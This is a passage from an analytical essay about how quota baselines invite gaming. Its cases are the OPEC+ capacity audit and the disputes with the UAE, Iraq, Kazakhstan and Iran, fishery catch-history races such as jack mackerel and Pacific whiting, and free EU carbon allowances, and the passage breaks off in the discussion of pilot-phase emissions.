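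The UAE's departure from OPEC on 1 May 2026 suggests that it did not expand capacity mainly to win a larger quota, although it used the new capacity to argue for a higher baseline and brought forward its target of 5 million barrels a day from 2030 to 2027. In November 2025 the alliance had approved a plan to base quotas on audited capacity from 2027, and the audit was already under way when the UAE left. The alliance was pumping about 89% of its estimated sustainable capacity in August 2025, going by the totals in Argus' *Opec+ to discuss update to production capacities* (2025). If quotas had been set at 90% of capacity, the UAE would have received about 3.8 million barrels a day based on the EIA's capacity figure, or 4.4 million based on its own, compared with the 3.4 million it had. If the UAE had spent so much mainly to win a larger quota, it would probably have stayed to receive it.

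The UAE had other reasons to leave, including a long political quarrel with Saudi Arabia. War had also made leaving easier. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February 2026, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz almost stopped, and UAE output nearly halved in March. The announcement barely moved the market because so much oil was already unable to reach buyers. Halabi and colleagues judge that the UAE wanted flexibility more than a higher quota. Amena Bakr of the analytics firm Kpler told The National that the UAE had invested too much to leave capacity idle.

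The UAE has since used more of that capacity. EconoTimes' *UAE September Crude Output Topped Hypothetical OPEC+ Quota by 470,000 Bpd* (2026) cites OPEC figures putting September output at 3.917 million barrels a day, though the state oil company disputed the Reuters report behind the article without giving its own figures. Output reached about 4.01 million in October. Shipping was still difficult, so these figures don't settle whether capacity is 4.2 or 4.85 million, but they are what one would expect if the UAE drilled the wells to sell oil. The Norwegian cement firms, by contrast, appear to have lost money on the extra tonnes they exported.

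The prospect of a higher baseline may still have led the UAE to build capacity sooner, which costs little when a producer plans to expand anyway. But a low-cost producer that expects oil demand to fall also has reason to hurry, and we cannot tell the two motives apart from the dates alone.

### How OPEC+ measures capacity

In 2024 OPEC+ hired three consultancies, IHS Markit, Wood Mackenzie and Rystad Energy, to judge how much each member could produce. Bloomberg reported that some members pressed the consultants for higher figures. Disagreements over the process delayed the new baselines from 2025 to 2026 and then to 2027. In May 2025 the ministers instructed OPEC's Secretariat to design a new mechanism for assessing capacity, according to a statement carried by the Saudi state news agency, SPA. They approved the mechanism on 30 November and said the assessed capacities would be the reference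 for the 2027 baselines (SHANA, *40th OPEC+ meeting sets course for market stability through 2026*, 2025).

The mechanism measures maximum sustainable capacity, which OPEC defines as the average daily crude output a country can reach within 90 days and then hold for a full year, with planned maintenance included (Argus, *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines*, 2025). The one-year requirement matters most because a country can raise output for a few weeks by postponing repairs or running its wells too hard, but a twelve-month average has to allow for repairs and the decline of the fields.

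Other agencies set easier tests. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mainly oil-importing countries, also allows 90 days to reach the rate but requires only that the country sustain it for an extended period. The EIA uses OPEC's term, "maximum sustainable capacity", but defines it as the highest rate a country could theoretically reach within a year if nothing went wrong. Two figures for "maximum sustainable capacity" can therefore differ without either being false.

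The Dallas consultancy DeGolyer and MacNaughton, which had certified Saudi Arabia's reserves in 2019, was chosen to assess 19 of the 22 countries then in the alliance. PE Media Network describes a field-by-field review of the age and condition of wells, the methods for maintaining reservoir pressure, approved projects and drilling schedules. Producers would find these details much harder to invent than a national total. The reviewers also have to allow for water, which makes up a growing share of an old field's output. A field that could sustain 4 million barrels a day five years ago might now need 30% more energy and equipment to produce 3.8 million.

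Russia, Venezuela and Iran objected to an American firm assessing their capacity. OPEC+ arranged for a non-American company to assess Russia and Venezuela, and gave Iran a separate rule. Pravda.ru's *OPEC+ Audits*, citing Reuters, identifies that company as Shri Chandra Energy & Data Processing. The reviews were to run from January to September 2026, so that ministers could approve the capacities and set quotas in November.

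Enterprise's *Opec+'s new capacity audit, explained*, which cites Bloomberg, says the alliance planned to set every member's quota at the same percentage of its capacity. This would fix a weakness of the old baselines, which could be higher than what a country was able to produce. A country with a baseline of 2 million barrels a day but capacity of only 1.8 million could accept a cut of 100,000, receive a quota of 1.9 million and keep pumping at full rate. Such cases were common; in October 2025, twelve of the eighteen members with quotas produced less than their quotas allowed.

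An equal percentage also rewards any member that raises its assessed capacity, and the plan has no cutoff date to limit this. Members may have their capacities reassessed every year, and the assessment takes account of planned drilling and new projects. The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, presented this as an advantage: "The process rewards those who invest in their upstream", meaning in oilfields and wells. Members of Norway's cement sales office had much the same incentive, and they overbuilt. The Reuters columnist Ron Bousso expects a wave of investment as countries try to raise their capacity before the audits, and PE Media Network warns of a capacity race that could end in a price crash. These are forecasts, and the big expansions now under way, in the UAE and Kazakhstan, began before the alliance approved the mechanism. The war has since made it difficult to tell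 how the plan affected spending in 2026.

### Iran's three-month window

For Iran, the alliance agreed to use average production in August, September and October 2026. Argus, one of the "secondary sources" whose estimates OPEC averages to monitor its members, reports that the figure comes from those outside publications and agencies. DeGolyer and MacNaughton's *OPEC+ keeps output increase on hold, approves new quota system* (2025), a summary on the auditor's own website, says the alliance would use Iran's domestic figures. This matters because Iran could inflate a domestic figure on paper but would have to produce more oil to raise an outside estimate. Argus's account is more specific, and PE Media Network gives the same one.

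On that account, the rule encourages Iran to inflate its output. Iran knew eight months in advance which months would count. If it pumped an extra 100,000 barrels a day throughout the window, or 9.2 million barrels in total, its baseline would rise by 100,000 barrels a day. With quotas at 90% of baseline, it could then produce about 33 million more barrels over the following year. It would have reason to do this even if it had to store the extra oil or sell it at a discount. It could also keep maintenance out of the window by postponing it until November, which members tested over a full year could not do.

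Iran's incentive was weaker than this arithmetic suggests, because Iran has been exempt from quotas. A higher baseline would help it only if the exemption ended, and Iran might get another assessment before then.

Iran's output fell instead of surging. Tehran Times' *Iran's monthly oil production up 26,000 bpd* (2026) puts July output at 2.478 million barrels a day, based on outside sources. Sözcü's *OPEC'in günlük ham petrol üretimi ağustosta arttı* (2026) uses the same data and reports 2.086 million for August. Mediafax's *Producția mondială de țiței a crescut în octombrie* (2026) gives about 1.91 million for October, 44,000 less than in September. Output from August to October averaged just under 2 million barrels a day, a fifth below July. Argus estimates that Iran produced 3.5 million in February, before the war.

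The war is the obvious explanation, so the episode is almost no evidence of what Iran would have done in peacetime. A producer that can't ship its oil can't easily inflate its output. But the episode does show that a short reference period can also badly understate a producer's capacity. The war had hit Iraq's production too. Iraq's output over the same three months averaged about 3.95 million barrels a day, which would have been its baseline under Iran's rule. The auditors assessed how much Iraq could produce, and their figure was almost a million barrels a day higher.

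### Iraq and Kazakhstan reject their figures

Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, reported for Reuters that the auditors had put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq still thought this too low, and its oil minister wrote to OPEC to insist on 5.2 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million*. UA.News' *Iraq rejects OPEC+ assessment of production capacity* (2026), citing the website OilPrice, reports that Iraq claimed about 6 million. The table compares these claims with the other figures for Iraq from the autumn of 2026.

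| Figure for Iraq | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| Quota, December 2026 | 4.431 |
| October output, OPEC's outside sources | 4.491 |
| October output, IEA | 4.6 |
| October output, as Iraq reported it | 4.888 |
| Sustainable capacity, IEA | 4.87 |
| Sustainable capacity, OPEC+ audit | about 4.9 |
| Capacity claimed in the minister's letter | 5.2 |
| Capacity claimed in other reports | about 6 |

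The audit and the IEA agree to within 1%, although they use different definitions and may have relied on some of the same data. Even Iraq's own October figure, which is 9% above the outside sources' figure, only just reaches the auditors' number. None of the published output figures supports 5.2 million, let alone 6 million, although Iraq could have unused capacity, since a single month's output shows only what a country produced.

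Iraq's claims have also been inconsistent. In May 2024 its then oil minister said that the country could already produce more than 5.5 million barrels a day, when OPEC's assessment was 4.8 million. War damage might explain why Iraq claimed less in its 2026 letter. The National's *Iraq's excessive oil output poses challenges for Opec* (2024) reported the 6 million figure as the oil ministry's production target for 2028. The assessment allows for planned projects, so Iraq had some reason to mention its plans, but a target two years away can't count as capacity reachable within 90 days.

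Iraq's gap of almost 400,000 barrels a day in the October figures looks suspicious, but Saudi Arabia had one too. ANI's *OPEC+ oil output rises 2.04 million barrels per day in Oct* (2026) shows that Saudi Arabia reported 10.56 million barrels a day that month, while the outside sources counted 9.19 million. Saudi Arabia also reported supplying only 9.20 million to the market, so most of its gap could be oil that went into storage. Iraq's gap may have a similar cause, or it may reflect Baghdad's trouble tracking production in the Kurdish region, which it does not fully control.

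Iraq's report is also surprising because a country that is over its quota normally wants its output to look small, since OPEC+ requires overproducers to make extra cuts later. By its own figures, Iraq exceeded its October quota by about 457,000 barrels a day, while the outside sources found an excess of only 60,000. The capacity audit may explain why Iraq was willing to report so much, since high output supports a claim to high capacity. However, Iraq's minister may not have regarded the figure as an admission of overproduction. He argued that the country was complying because its exports were within the limit, although the quotas apply to production.

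The real increase in Iraq's output is just as hard to interpret. By October its production was above the February level of 4.23 million barrels a day, while Saudi Arabia and Kuwait were still well below theirs. Iraq could have been trying to prove its capacity while the consultations continued. But it had reason enough to pump as much as possible anyway, because it had lost more production to the war than any other Gulf member and oil was selling at around $90 a barrel.

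If quotas were set at 90% of capacity, the auditors' figure would give Iraq about 4.41 million barrels a day, slightly less than it has now. Raising its assessed capacity to 5.2 million would add about 240,000 barrels a day to that quota if ministers kept the alliance's total fixed, and the other members' quotas would have to fall by the same amount combined. At $90 a barrel, Iraq's gain would be worth about $8 billion a year before costs.

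Kazakhstan has more new capacity to support its objection. An expansion of the Tengiz field, led by the American company Chevron at a cost of about $48 billion, began production in January 2025 and was designed to add 260,000 barrels a day. Chevron had nearly finished it before OPEC+ settled on the new mechanism, so it is weak evidence that producers add capacity to win larger quotas. Kazakhstan has disclosed neither the auditors' capacity figure nor its own. UA.News' *Kazakhstan asks OPEC+ to raise oil capacity assessment* (2026) gives the country's quota as 1.628 million barrels a day and the IEA's estimate of its October output as 1.76 million.

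The dispute may depend on how auditors treat limits on exports. More than 80% of Kazakhstan's exported oil leaves through a pipeline to the Russian coast, and the operator suspended loading in July after drones struck tankers at the terminal. Output of oil and condensate, a light liquid that comes up with gas, then fell from 2.07 to 1.63 million barrels a day. An auditor could reasonably count either what the wells can produce or what the country can get to market, and OPEC does not specify which in its published definition.

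### An endorsement without quotas

The ministers met online on 29 November 2026. TASS's *OPEC+ Maximum Sustainable Production Capacity assessment to be over by April 2027* (2026) reports, citing OPEC's statement, that they endorsed the results as the benchmark for 2027 but let several countries continue discussions with the consultants until the end of March. They postponed a decision on output levels to 6 June 2027, or earlier if the market allowed. Astakhova and colleagues, however, report that Iraq held up the assessment and that delegates expected existing quotas to continue through the first quarter. Both accounts can be true, since members can accept an audit as their benchmark and still dispute its numbers.

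The next day an Iraqi deputy prime minister, Mohsen al-Mandalawi, said Iraq was in talks to raise its quota to 5.9 million barrels a day, according to Khaleej Times' *Iraq in talks with Opec to raise oil quota to 5.9 million* (2026). That is a fifth more than the auditors think the country can produce.

The auditors have at least given the other members a reason to refuse unsupported claims. In the 1980s, OPEC governments could add tens of billions of barrels to their stated reserves, and nobody had the data to contradict them. Now a member that claims a capacity of 6 million barrels a day has to explain which fields the oil would come from. The check would be stronger if outsiders could see the results. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* (2026) notes that the ministers published neither the national figures nor the names of the countries that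 asked for more talks. If Iraq's number rises by March, analysts will struggle to tell whether Iraq produced better evidence or pushed harder.

Iraq has some leverage over the audit. Earlier in 2026, weeks after the UAE left, it threatened to leave OPEC if the audit gave it too low a figure. It later withdrew the threat, but with the UAE gone, losing Iraq as well would leave the alliance controlling much less of the world's oil. The other members might prefer a generous assessment to losing Iraq. An accurate audit can't remove this problem and may even cause it, since a country that learns its capacity is lower than it claimed has less to gain by staying. Angola left after receiving a lower target than it had asked for.

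An audit also doesn't prevent a country from drilling wells only to obtain a larger quota, because accurate auditors will credit any real capacity. Saudi Arabia may not consider this a fault, since it wants the system to encourage investment. But it is a problem for an alliance trying to hold down supply. Members can spend heavily on capacity without changing their relative shares, and the idle wells make it more tempting to exceed a quota or leave.

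For now, the pressure is weaker than it might be, because war and damaged equipment are limiting many members' output more than the quotas are. Jorge Leon of Rystad Energy calculates, in Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026), that the alliance will enter 2027 producing over 2 million barrels a day less than its quotas allow. A higher baseline is therefore useful mainly for the years after the fighting ends. Members will soon have another chance to raise theirs, since the assessment for 2028 is due to begin in March 2027, the same month the talks over the first assessment are supposed to finish.

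## Fishing to build a catch history before quotas

Governments have divided quotas among fishing boats far more often than among oil producers, usually based on past catches. Many manage fisheries through catch shares. Each year the government sets a total allowable catch, the most the whole fleet may land, and each owner may take a fixed share of it. Owners can often sell or lease their shares, so the first allocation gives them something valuable, usually for free.

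*How Have Catch Shares Been Allocated?* (Lynham 2013) traced the first allocation in 158 large fisheries that had adopted tradable quotas by 2004. About 54% of them allocated all or nearly all shares by historical catch, 6% divided the catch equally, 3% used auctions, and the rest combined methods. In total, 91% allocated at least some shares by historical catch. That figure may be too low, because the paper's country-by-country table counts 154 fisheries that used catch records, or 97%. An owner who hears that quotas are coming can therefore be fairly sure that catch records will matter, but not which years will count.

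When quotas are split equally, fishers have no reason to catch more beforehand, except perhaps to qualify for a share. None of the eleven fisheries that used equal shares later revised the allocation, whereas 41% of those that used catch records did. This comparison overstates the advantage of equal shares, though, because governments mostly chose them where the boats already caught similar amounts.

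### What an extra tonne on the record is worth

Vessel owners can afford to lose more money landing an extra tonne of fish if it will earn them more quota. Basing quotas on average landings over several years reduces the quota that the extra tonne earns. Suppose an owner could afford to lose up to $1,000 on the tonne if the government used a single year's landings. A three-year average would reduce this limit to about $333 and a ten-year average to $100, because a tonne landed in one year raises the average by only a third or a tenth of a tonne.

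A boat owner who expects quotas will probably begin by spending more days at sea. If the share he expects is valuable enough, he may return a laid-up boat to service or keep fishing after the catch no longer covers the cost of fuel. Newcomers also have a reason to enter, since a few unprofitable seasons may earn them a permanent share. Where officials kept bad records, an owner can claim that he landed more than he did instead of fishing more.

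Boats also crowd into fisheries when nobody is discussing individual quotas. If the government limits only the total catch, or sets no limit, each owner gains by catching fish before the others do, and so by buying a bigger or faster boat. Fisheries managers call this the race for fish. It makes it hard to tell whether a fleet is growing because owners want a catch history, unless the timing of the growth or the owners' losses suggest that the catch history was their main reason for fishing.

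New Zealand prevented a late rush to catch more fish by basing quotas on seasons that had already ended. It introduced quotas for 26 species on 1 October 1986, and based those for inshore fish on catches from 1982 to 1984. In 1985 the fisheries ministry had sent each fisher its estimate of his catches and asked him to choose two of the three years. The average of those two years became his provisional quota. Fishers could no longer increase their catches for those years, but they could dispute the record, and according to Lynham a lengthy appeals process followed. The appeals do not show how many claims were false, because an honest fisher with poor paperwork would also have appealed.

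Letting fishers choose their years raised baselines without anyone lying. A boat that landed 80, 100 and 120 tonnes had an average of 100 but could claim 110 by using its best two years. The New Zealand government needed to reduce catches in some of these fisheries, so it tried to buy quota back. Fishers asked such high prices that its auction achieved only about a quarter of the necessary cuts. It then offered a fixed price, threatened compulsory reductions, and imposed the remaining cuts on everyone. Sissenwine and Mace, whom Lynham cites, concluded that the buy-back cost more than the real reductions in catch were worth. South Australia's rock lobster managers were even more generous at first. They let each licence holder pick the formula that suited him best, then scaled all the results down by the same percentage to fit the total.

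Iceland let owners keep building their catch records after it introduced quotas. In 1984 it set quotas for boats fishing cod and haddock, based mostly on their catches in the previous three years. From 1985 to 1987, however, an owner could choose limits on fishing effort instead, land as much as those limits allowed, and use the high catches to obtain a larger share. This directly rewarded owners for inflating their catches, although Lynham does not report how many owners took advantage of it. He adds that Iceland now normally uses the three most recent years when it brings in quotas for another fishery, so owners who see a new scheme coming know roughly which seasons will count.

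### The jack mackerel treaty

In these national schemes, one government could eventually impose a decision, but nobody had that power over jack mackerel, which fleets catch off Chile and Peru and on the high seas beyond. Australia, Chile and New Zealand opened talks in 2006 on a body to manage such fisheries, the South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation (SPRFMO). The participants adopted its treaty in November 2009, and it took effect in August 2012. States were therefore negotiating limits for more than six years while their ships kept fishing, and each could expect its catch record to influence its eventual share.

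The most detailed account is a 2013 paper by SPRFMO officials, which New Zealand (2023) submitted in support of a legal memorandum. It shows that the distant-water fleets arrived before the talks began. Ships from Belize, China, the European Union, the Faroe Islands, Korea, Russia and Vanuatu entered or re-entered the fishery after 2000, and their catches rose rapidly until 2007. The ordinary race for fish is enough to explain the start of this growth. From 2006, the talks gave states a second reason to send ships.

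A meeting in Chile from 30 April to 4 May 2007 adopted a voluntary freeze, according to SPRFMO's *Third International Meeting* (2007). Under SPRFMO's *Interim Measures Adopted by Participants in Negotiations*, which were not legally binding, each state would hold the combined tonnage of its ships in 2008 and 2009 to the level recorded in 2007. Almost eight months of 2007 remained, so a state could raise its baseline by sending another ship before the end of the year. The limit was based on the ships' size, not their catch, and a state could use satellite tracking or even port-call records to prove that a ship had been present. States that had fished there in the past but not in 2007 could return, subject only to "voluntary restraint".

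In the same document, the negotiators froze bottom fishing at its average level for 2002 to 2006, which nobody could still raise by fishing more. They clearly knew how to choose a closed reference period, and probably left the one for mackerel open because states whose fleets were still expanding would have rejected an earlier year.

The next table shows six of the distant-water fleets in 2007, with data from SPRFMO's *Interim secretariat report on participants fishing pelagic stocks in the Area* (2008). It omits Belize, whose catch was confidential. Vanuatu and the Cook Islands reported their ships in an older unit of tonnage, so their figures are only roughly comparable with the others.

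| Flag | Ships | Tonnage of ships | Jack mackerel caught, tonnes | Catch per ton of ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 | 55,672 | 140,582 | 2.5 |
| European Community | 8 | 62,999 | 123,511 | 2.0 |
| Vanuatu | 4 | 31,220 | 112,501 | 3.6 |
| Faroe Islands | 3 | 23,415 | 38,700 | 1.7 |
| Korea | 3 | 10,473 | 10,940 | 1.0 |
| Cook Islands | 3 | 12,613 | 7 | less than 0.001 |

The three Cook Islands ships caught seven tonnes in total. At Korea's rate, the lowest of the other five, they would have caught about 13,000 tonnes. A fourth ship, larger than the other three combined, towed an experimental net with an open end, from which fish could escape. The secretariat also received tracking data for this ship, but left the ship out of the Cook Islands' tonnage. This may be innocent, since a crew testing new gear might tow an open net and the other ships might have arrived late in the season.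 Still, under a rule that counted ships' tonnage, a state could establish a baseline while catching hardly any fish.

By November 2009 the organisation's scientists believed that fishing had probably exceeded sustainable levels since at least 2002. The participants agreed to hold their catches from 2010 onwards to the levels they had recorded in 2007, 2008 or 2009. They again chose a reference period that had not yet ended, this time with nearly seven weeks left. A state that had fished there in earlier years, but not in 2007 or 2008, could count ships that entered the fishery in 2009, provided it reported their tonnage by 31 December.

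New Zealand's lead negotiator, Gerard van Bohemen, told the broadcaster RNZ during that final round that Russia, Peru and China were among the states resisting catch allocations before the treaty took effect. Their resistance doesn't show that they were trying to build up their catch records, because a state that only wanted to keep fishing would also have resisted. Scoop's *Rules to manage the ghosts of South Pacific fish?*, an advocacy piece from the time, does describe a rush to "stack up" catch history for future claims.

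### A trawler without fishing gear

The clearest case of a doubtful claim involves the *Lafayette*, a Russian-flagged former oil tanker. On 17 November 2009, three days after the talks ended, Russia notified the secretariat that the ship would fish for jack mackerel that season. Its tonnage of 49,173 nearly matched the combined tonnage of China's eleven ships in 2007. News reports described it as a processing ship, which takes in fish that other boats catch, but Russia insisted that it was a trawler and reported on 30 December that it was actively fishing.

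French officials inspected the *Lafayette* in Tahiti on 24 January 2010 and found no fishing gear on board. Tracking data later placed the ship near Micronesia in the last four days of December, on the far side of the Pacific from the mackerel. The secretariat at first left it off the list of active ships, then added it in April 2010 because the tracking data placed it inside the treaty area, and removed it in March 2012.

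Russia also reported that the *Lafayette* had caught 41,315 tonnes of mackerel in 2010. Peru reported 40,516 tonnes for that year, and four of its boats had transferred 31,275 tonnes to the *Lafayette*. The two governments had probably counted many of the same fish, so the scientists kept Peru's figure in their 2012 assessment and entered zero for Russia. Removing the ship's tonnage from the baseline was harder. Russia argued that the ship had valid certificates as a fishing vessel, and that Russia could not fully investigate a private company without an inspection report signed by both sides. In early 2012 the participants left the tonnage in their table and noted in a footnote that the ship was probably incapable of fishing in 2009 or 2010.

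These records soon mattered because the first binding limits, agreed in early 2013, grew out of a European proposal to hold each member's tonnage to its level in 2007, 2008 or 2009 and to divide the catch in proportion to catches in 2010. Russia objected to the limits, and the dispute went to a review panel. The *Lafayette* was commercially useful as a processing ship even if it won Russia no quota, so calling it a trawler added little expense. Sending real trawlers to catch 41,000 tonnes would have cost much more.

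Meanwhile, the stock had collapsed. In 2010 the scientists put its total weight at 2.1 million tonnes, down 79% since 2001 and only 9% to 14% of what it would have been without fishing. Competition for catch history can explain only part of this. The six fleets in the table took about 426,000 tonnes of jack mackerel in 2007, roughly a fifth of the total catch of more than 2 million tonnes. Boats from the coastal countries took most of the total. Natural causes also contributed, since the number of young fish joining the stock from 2005 to 2009 averaged only 30% of its long-term level. Even so, the open baselines gave states a reason to keep ships in the fishery when fishing most needed to fall.

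The scientists calculated that the stock was certain to keep shrinking if catches stayed at their 2010 level, and would roughly double by 2020 if states halved them. The participants agreed to limit catches to 60% of the 2010 figure in 2011 and 40% in 2012. By 2025 the species had recovered, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *In the South Pacific, a Prime Chance to Improve Fisheries Management* (2025). In March 2026, members were still working on a permanent procedure for managing the catch, according to Mongabay's *Modest controls put on freewheeling squid fleet at South Pacific fisheries meeting* (2026).

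### The control date for Pacific whiting

American managers try to stop such races by setting a cutoff date, which they call a control date. They warn fishers, often years before designing any quotas, that catches after that date may not count. Managers can still decide to count later catches, so the warning weakens the incentive to build up a record but doesn't remove it.

The control date for Pacific whiting, a fish that trawlers catch off Washington, Oregon and California, stood for so long that it was disputed in court. In January 2004 the National Marine Fisheries Service announced a control date of 6 November 2003, which had already passed, so nobody could rush to catch more fish before it. The quotas began on 1 January 2011, more than seven years after the control date. Boats received quotas based on their catches from 1994 to 2003, and onshore processors received quotas based on the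 fish they had handled from 1998 to 2004.

The fishing company Pacific Dawn and several others sued, arguing that the agency had ignored recent activity. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendants' and Intervenor-Defendants' Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* (2013) recounts the history of the case. Federal law requires managers to consider "current and historical harvests" when they first divide up a fishery. In December 2011 the court ruled for the companies. It accepted that the control date was procedurally valid, but found that the agency had applied it inconsistently. The agency had counted 2004 for processors and catches up to 2006 for overfished species, without properly explaining why boats' whiting catches should stop counting in 2003.

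The agency spent the next year comparing other reference periods. The table shows how each would have changed the quotas of boats delivering to shore.

| Years that would count | Permits gaining quota | Permits losing quota | Quota changing hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994–2007 | 27 | 38 | 6.3% |
| 1994–2010 | 25 | 40 | 9.0% |
| 2000–2010 | 28 | 37 | 17.4% |

Adding seven years of catches would have moved only 9% of the quota, because most of the boats had fished fairly steadily. The last option moved more, partly because it also dropped the 1990s. The agency valued the quota at stake under that option at $3.7 million.

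The agency kept the original years. It argued in the Federal Register's *Fisheries Off West Coast States; Pacific Coast Groundfish Fishery; Trawl Rationalization Program* (2013) that counting later catches would reward anyone who had expanded in the hope of more quota and penalise those who had heeded the warning. It also wanted fishers elsewhere to take the next control date seriously. Processors kept their extra year because the first notice had not made clear that the date applied to them. Some participants supported the original years even though a later cutoff would have given them more quota.

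When the companies sued again, the strongest precedent for arguing that the control date was too old was a 1996 ruling on halibut and sablefish quotas off Alaska. An appeal court had accepted a three-year gap between the end of the reference period and the final rule, but said that it "pushed the limits of reasonableness". The whiting gap was seven years to the first quotas and more than nine to the agency's second decision. The district court nevertheless accepted it in December 2013, because the programme was complicated, the litigation had itself caused some of the delay, and the agency had by then studied the later catches before rejecting them. The companies lost their appeal in the Ninth Circuit's *Pacific Dawn LLC v. Pritzker* (2016). The same control date had failed in 2011, so the outcome depended less on the date's age than on how well the agency could justify it.

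The drawback of an old cutoff date is that some quota goes to people who have stopped fishing. Thirty-four permits with no whiting landings after 2003 received about a tenth of the quota in their parts of the fishery. Pacific Dawn, in a statement carried by Courthouse News, called this a windfall at the expense of companies that truly depended on whiting. The agency replied that many of the owners had used other permits or fished elsewhere. By its count, only nine permits belonged to owners who had apparently not fished at all off the West Coast or Alaska since 2003, and these held 1.3% of the quota for boats delivering to shore and 1.0% of that for boats delivering at sea. With this count, the agency answered the charge that it rewarded people who had left fishing, but not the complaint that active whiting boats would have to buy or lease quota from owners who weren't using it.

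Those purchases moved money between owners but didn't leave fish uncaught. In 2011, the first year of the quotas, the fleet landed 98.3% of the whiting it was allowed. In British Columbia, the government based its 1997 quotas on trawl catches from 1986 to 1989, and owners who had entered in the late 1980s and early 1990s were unhappy for similar reasons.

### Speculation or ordinary racing

The agency bases its belief that the control date discouraged speculation on its reasoning about incentives and on what fishers told it about their business decisions. It admitted in the Federal Register that "no mechanism exists to separate speculative from non-speculative effort". The small change from adding later catches does not show that the control date discouraged speculation, because the boats might have fished just as steadily without a warning.

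The companies that sued show how hard it is to infer motive from landings. The Ninth Circuit noted that they had been much more active in the years just before 2010 than in the period that counted. They could have been gambling on a later cutoff. However, two of them were processors in Washington, and their activity may have grown because whiting landings were moving north, driven by where the fish were and where companies had invested in ports.

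Lynham's database cannot settle the question either, because it records how governments allocated quotas, not how fishers behaved beforehand. He warns that it would be extremely difficult to establish causes from such observations. Researchers could look for speculative fishing by comparing fishers who expected quotas with similar fishers who did not, or by checking for money-losing trips that stopped once the reference period had closed. The second method requires data on costs as well as catches. Röller and Steen also needed cost data to argue that Norway's cement exports lost money.

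The South Pacific squid fleet grew greatly with little incentive from a catch-history rule. Negotiators left squid out of the region's 2007 freeze. According to Mongabay's *The squid rush in the South Pacific is forcing regulators to act* (2026), the number of squid ships there rose from 14 in 2000 to more than 500 in 2025, almost all of them Chinese. Reported catches fell from over 1 million tonnes in 2014 to about 600,000 in 2024. Some owners may have wanted a catch record in case quotas came, but the profits from squid could have been reason enough to fish. In March 2026 SPRFMO's members lowered the maximum number of squid ships from 766 to 651, which still leaves the fleet room to grow.

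## Emissions and output raised to win free EU carbon allowances

The European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which began in 2005, caps the carbon dioxide that power stations, steelworks, cement works and other large plants may emit. It covers about 12,000 plants in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Owners must hand over one allowance for every tonne a plant emits, and the cap falls over time. They can buy allowances at government auctions or from each other, but industry has received most of what it needs for free. A free allowance is worth its market price whether the owner uses it or sells it, so basing free allowances on a plant's emissions or output gives its owner a reason to emit or produce more.

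### What an extra tonne earned in each phase

In the pilot phase, from 2005 to 2007, each government wrote a national plan for sharing out allowances. The scheme had not yet produced verified emissions data, so governments relied on estimates of what companies emitted, according to the American environmental group EDF. This let companies inflate their claims. Each tonne a company added to its estimate could bring it an allowance a year for three years, and its only risk was that an official would notice.

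Once a plan was final, a plant could not enlarge its pilot-phase allocation by emitting more. Matthes, Graichen and Repenning point out in *The environmental effectiveness and economic efficiency of the European Union Emissions Trading* (2005) that every tonne emitted uses up an allowance the owner could have sold, so a plant with free allowances has as much reason to cut emissions as one that buys them. They found exceptions in the national plans. Germany intended to adjust some allocations afterwards, which would have cancelled the carbon price for those plants. Five of the six countries they studied stopped giving allowances to plants that closed, so an owner could gain by keeping an old plant open.

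When governments drafted their plans for the second phase (2008 to 2012) in 2006, they already had verified emissions for 2005. France set each plant's allowances by combining its 2005 emissions with a forecast of growth in its sector, according to Marchioro, in *Carbon Permits, Plant Emissions and Industry Dynamics*, a recent study of French factories. An owner who guessed in 2005 that the year would count had a strong incentive to emit more. Suppose a government gave each plant allowances for 90% of its base-year emissions in each of the five years. An extra tonne emitted in 2005 would use up one pilot-phase allowance and earn 4.5 later ones, minus any cut the government applied to all plants. If both kinds of allowance had the same price, the expected gain would cover the tonne's carbon cost even if the owner saw only a one-in-four chance that 2005 would count. Pilot-phase allowances also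 expired at the end of 2007, so an owner with too many lost little by using them up.

In 2013 the EU replaced the national plans with a common rule. Power stations generally had to buy their allowances, while factories received free ones by this formula:

free allowances = historic output × benchmark × correction factor

The benchmark is a number of allowances per tonne of product, which the EU derived from the cleanest tenth of plants in 2007 and 2008. For clinker, the material that mills grind into cement, it was 0.766. The correction factor, 0.9427 in 2013, reduces the total allocation to the available supply. Historic output was the plant's median for 2005 to 2008 or for 2009 and 2010, whichever was higher. Plants no longer received extra allowances for higher emissions. Higher output in those years would have brought more allowances, but the EU announced the rule in April 2011, after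 both periods had ended.

New plants had no operating history, so the EU based their free allowances on capacity. This gave owners a reason to run a new plant unusually hard while officials were measuring it. *EU ETS, Free Allocations and Activity Level Thresholds* (Branger, Ponssard and colleagues, 2015) reports that industry representatives said in a private conversation that, if demand had been growing, this might have distorted output more than other rules would have. That shows people in the industry saw the opportunity, but not how many owners took it.

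Since 2021, free allowances have followed recent output, so the reward for producing recurs every year. Authorities raise or lower a plant's allocation when its average output over two years differs from its historic level by more than 15%.

Making a tonne of clinker emits about 0.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so it uses up about 0.8 allowances. Under a one-off baseline, the owner bears that whole cost. If allowances instead followed output exactly, the same tonne would earn 0.72 allowances the next year, at the 2013 values of the benchmark and correction factor. Updating would therefore refund nine tenths of the carbon cost. This encourages production, but a typical plant still would not profit from making clinker that it could sell only at a loss. It would profit only if an extra tonne earned far more than 0.72 allowances, as it did between 2013 and 2020 for plants just below a threshold.

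### Did the pilot phase raise emissions?

*Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Buchner and Ellerman, 2006) reported that emissions in the first year were about 4% below the number of allowances, based on figures released in May 2006. Either issuing too many allowances or cutting emissions could produce such a surplus, so separating the two effects requires an estimate of what plants would have emitted without the scheme.

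Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, used historical industrial emissions to estimate what each country would have emitted from 2005 to 2007 without the scheme. They used a dynamic panel model, which follows many countries over many years and lets each country's emissions depend partly on its own emissions the year before. They then compared the estimates with the allowances and the verified emissions, counting emissions below the estimate as abatement and emissions above it as "emissions inflation". Anderson and Di Maria (2011), a revised version with the same title, changed the results considerably.

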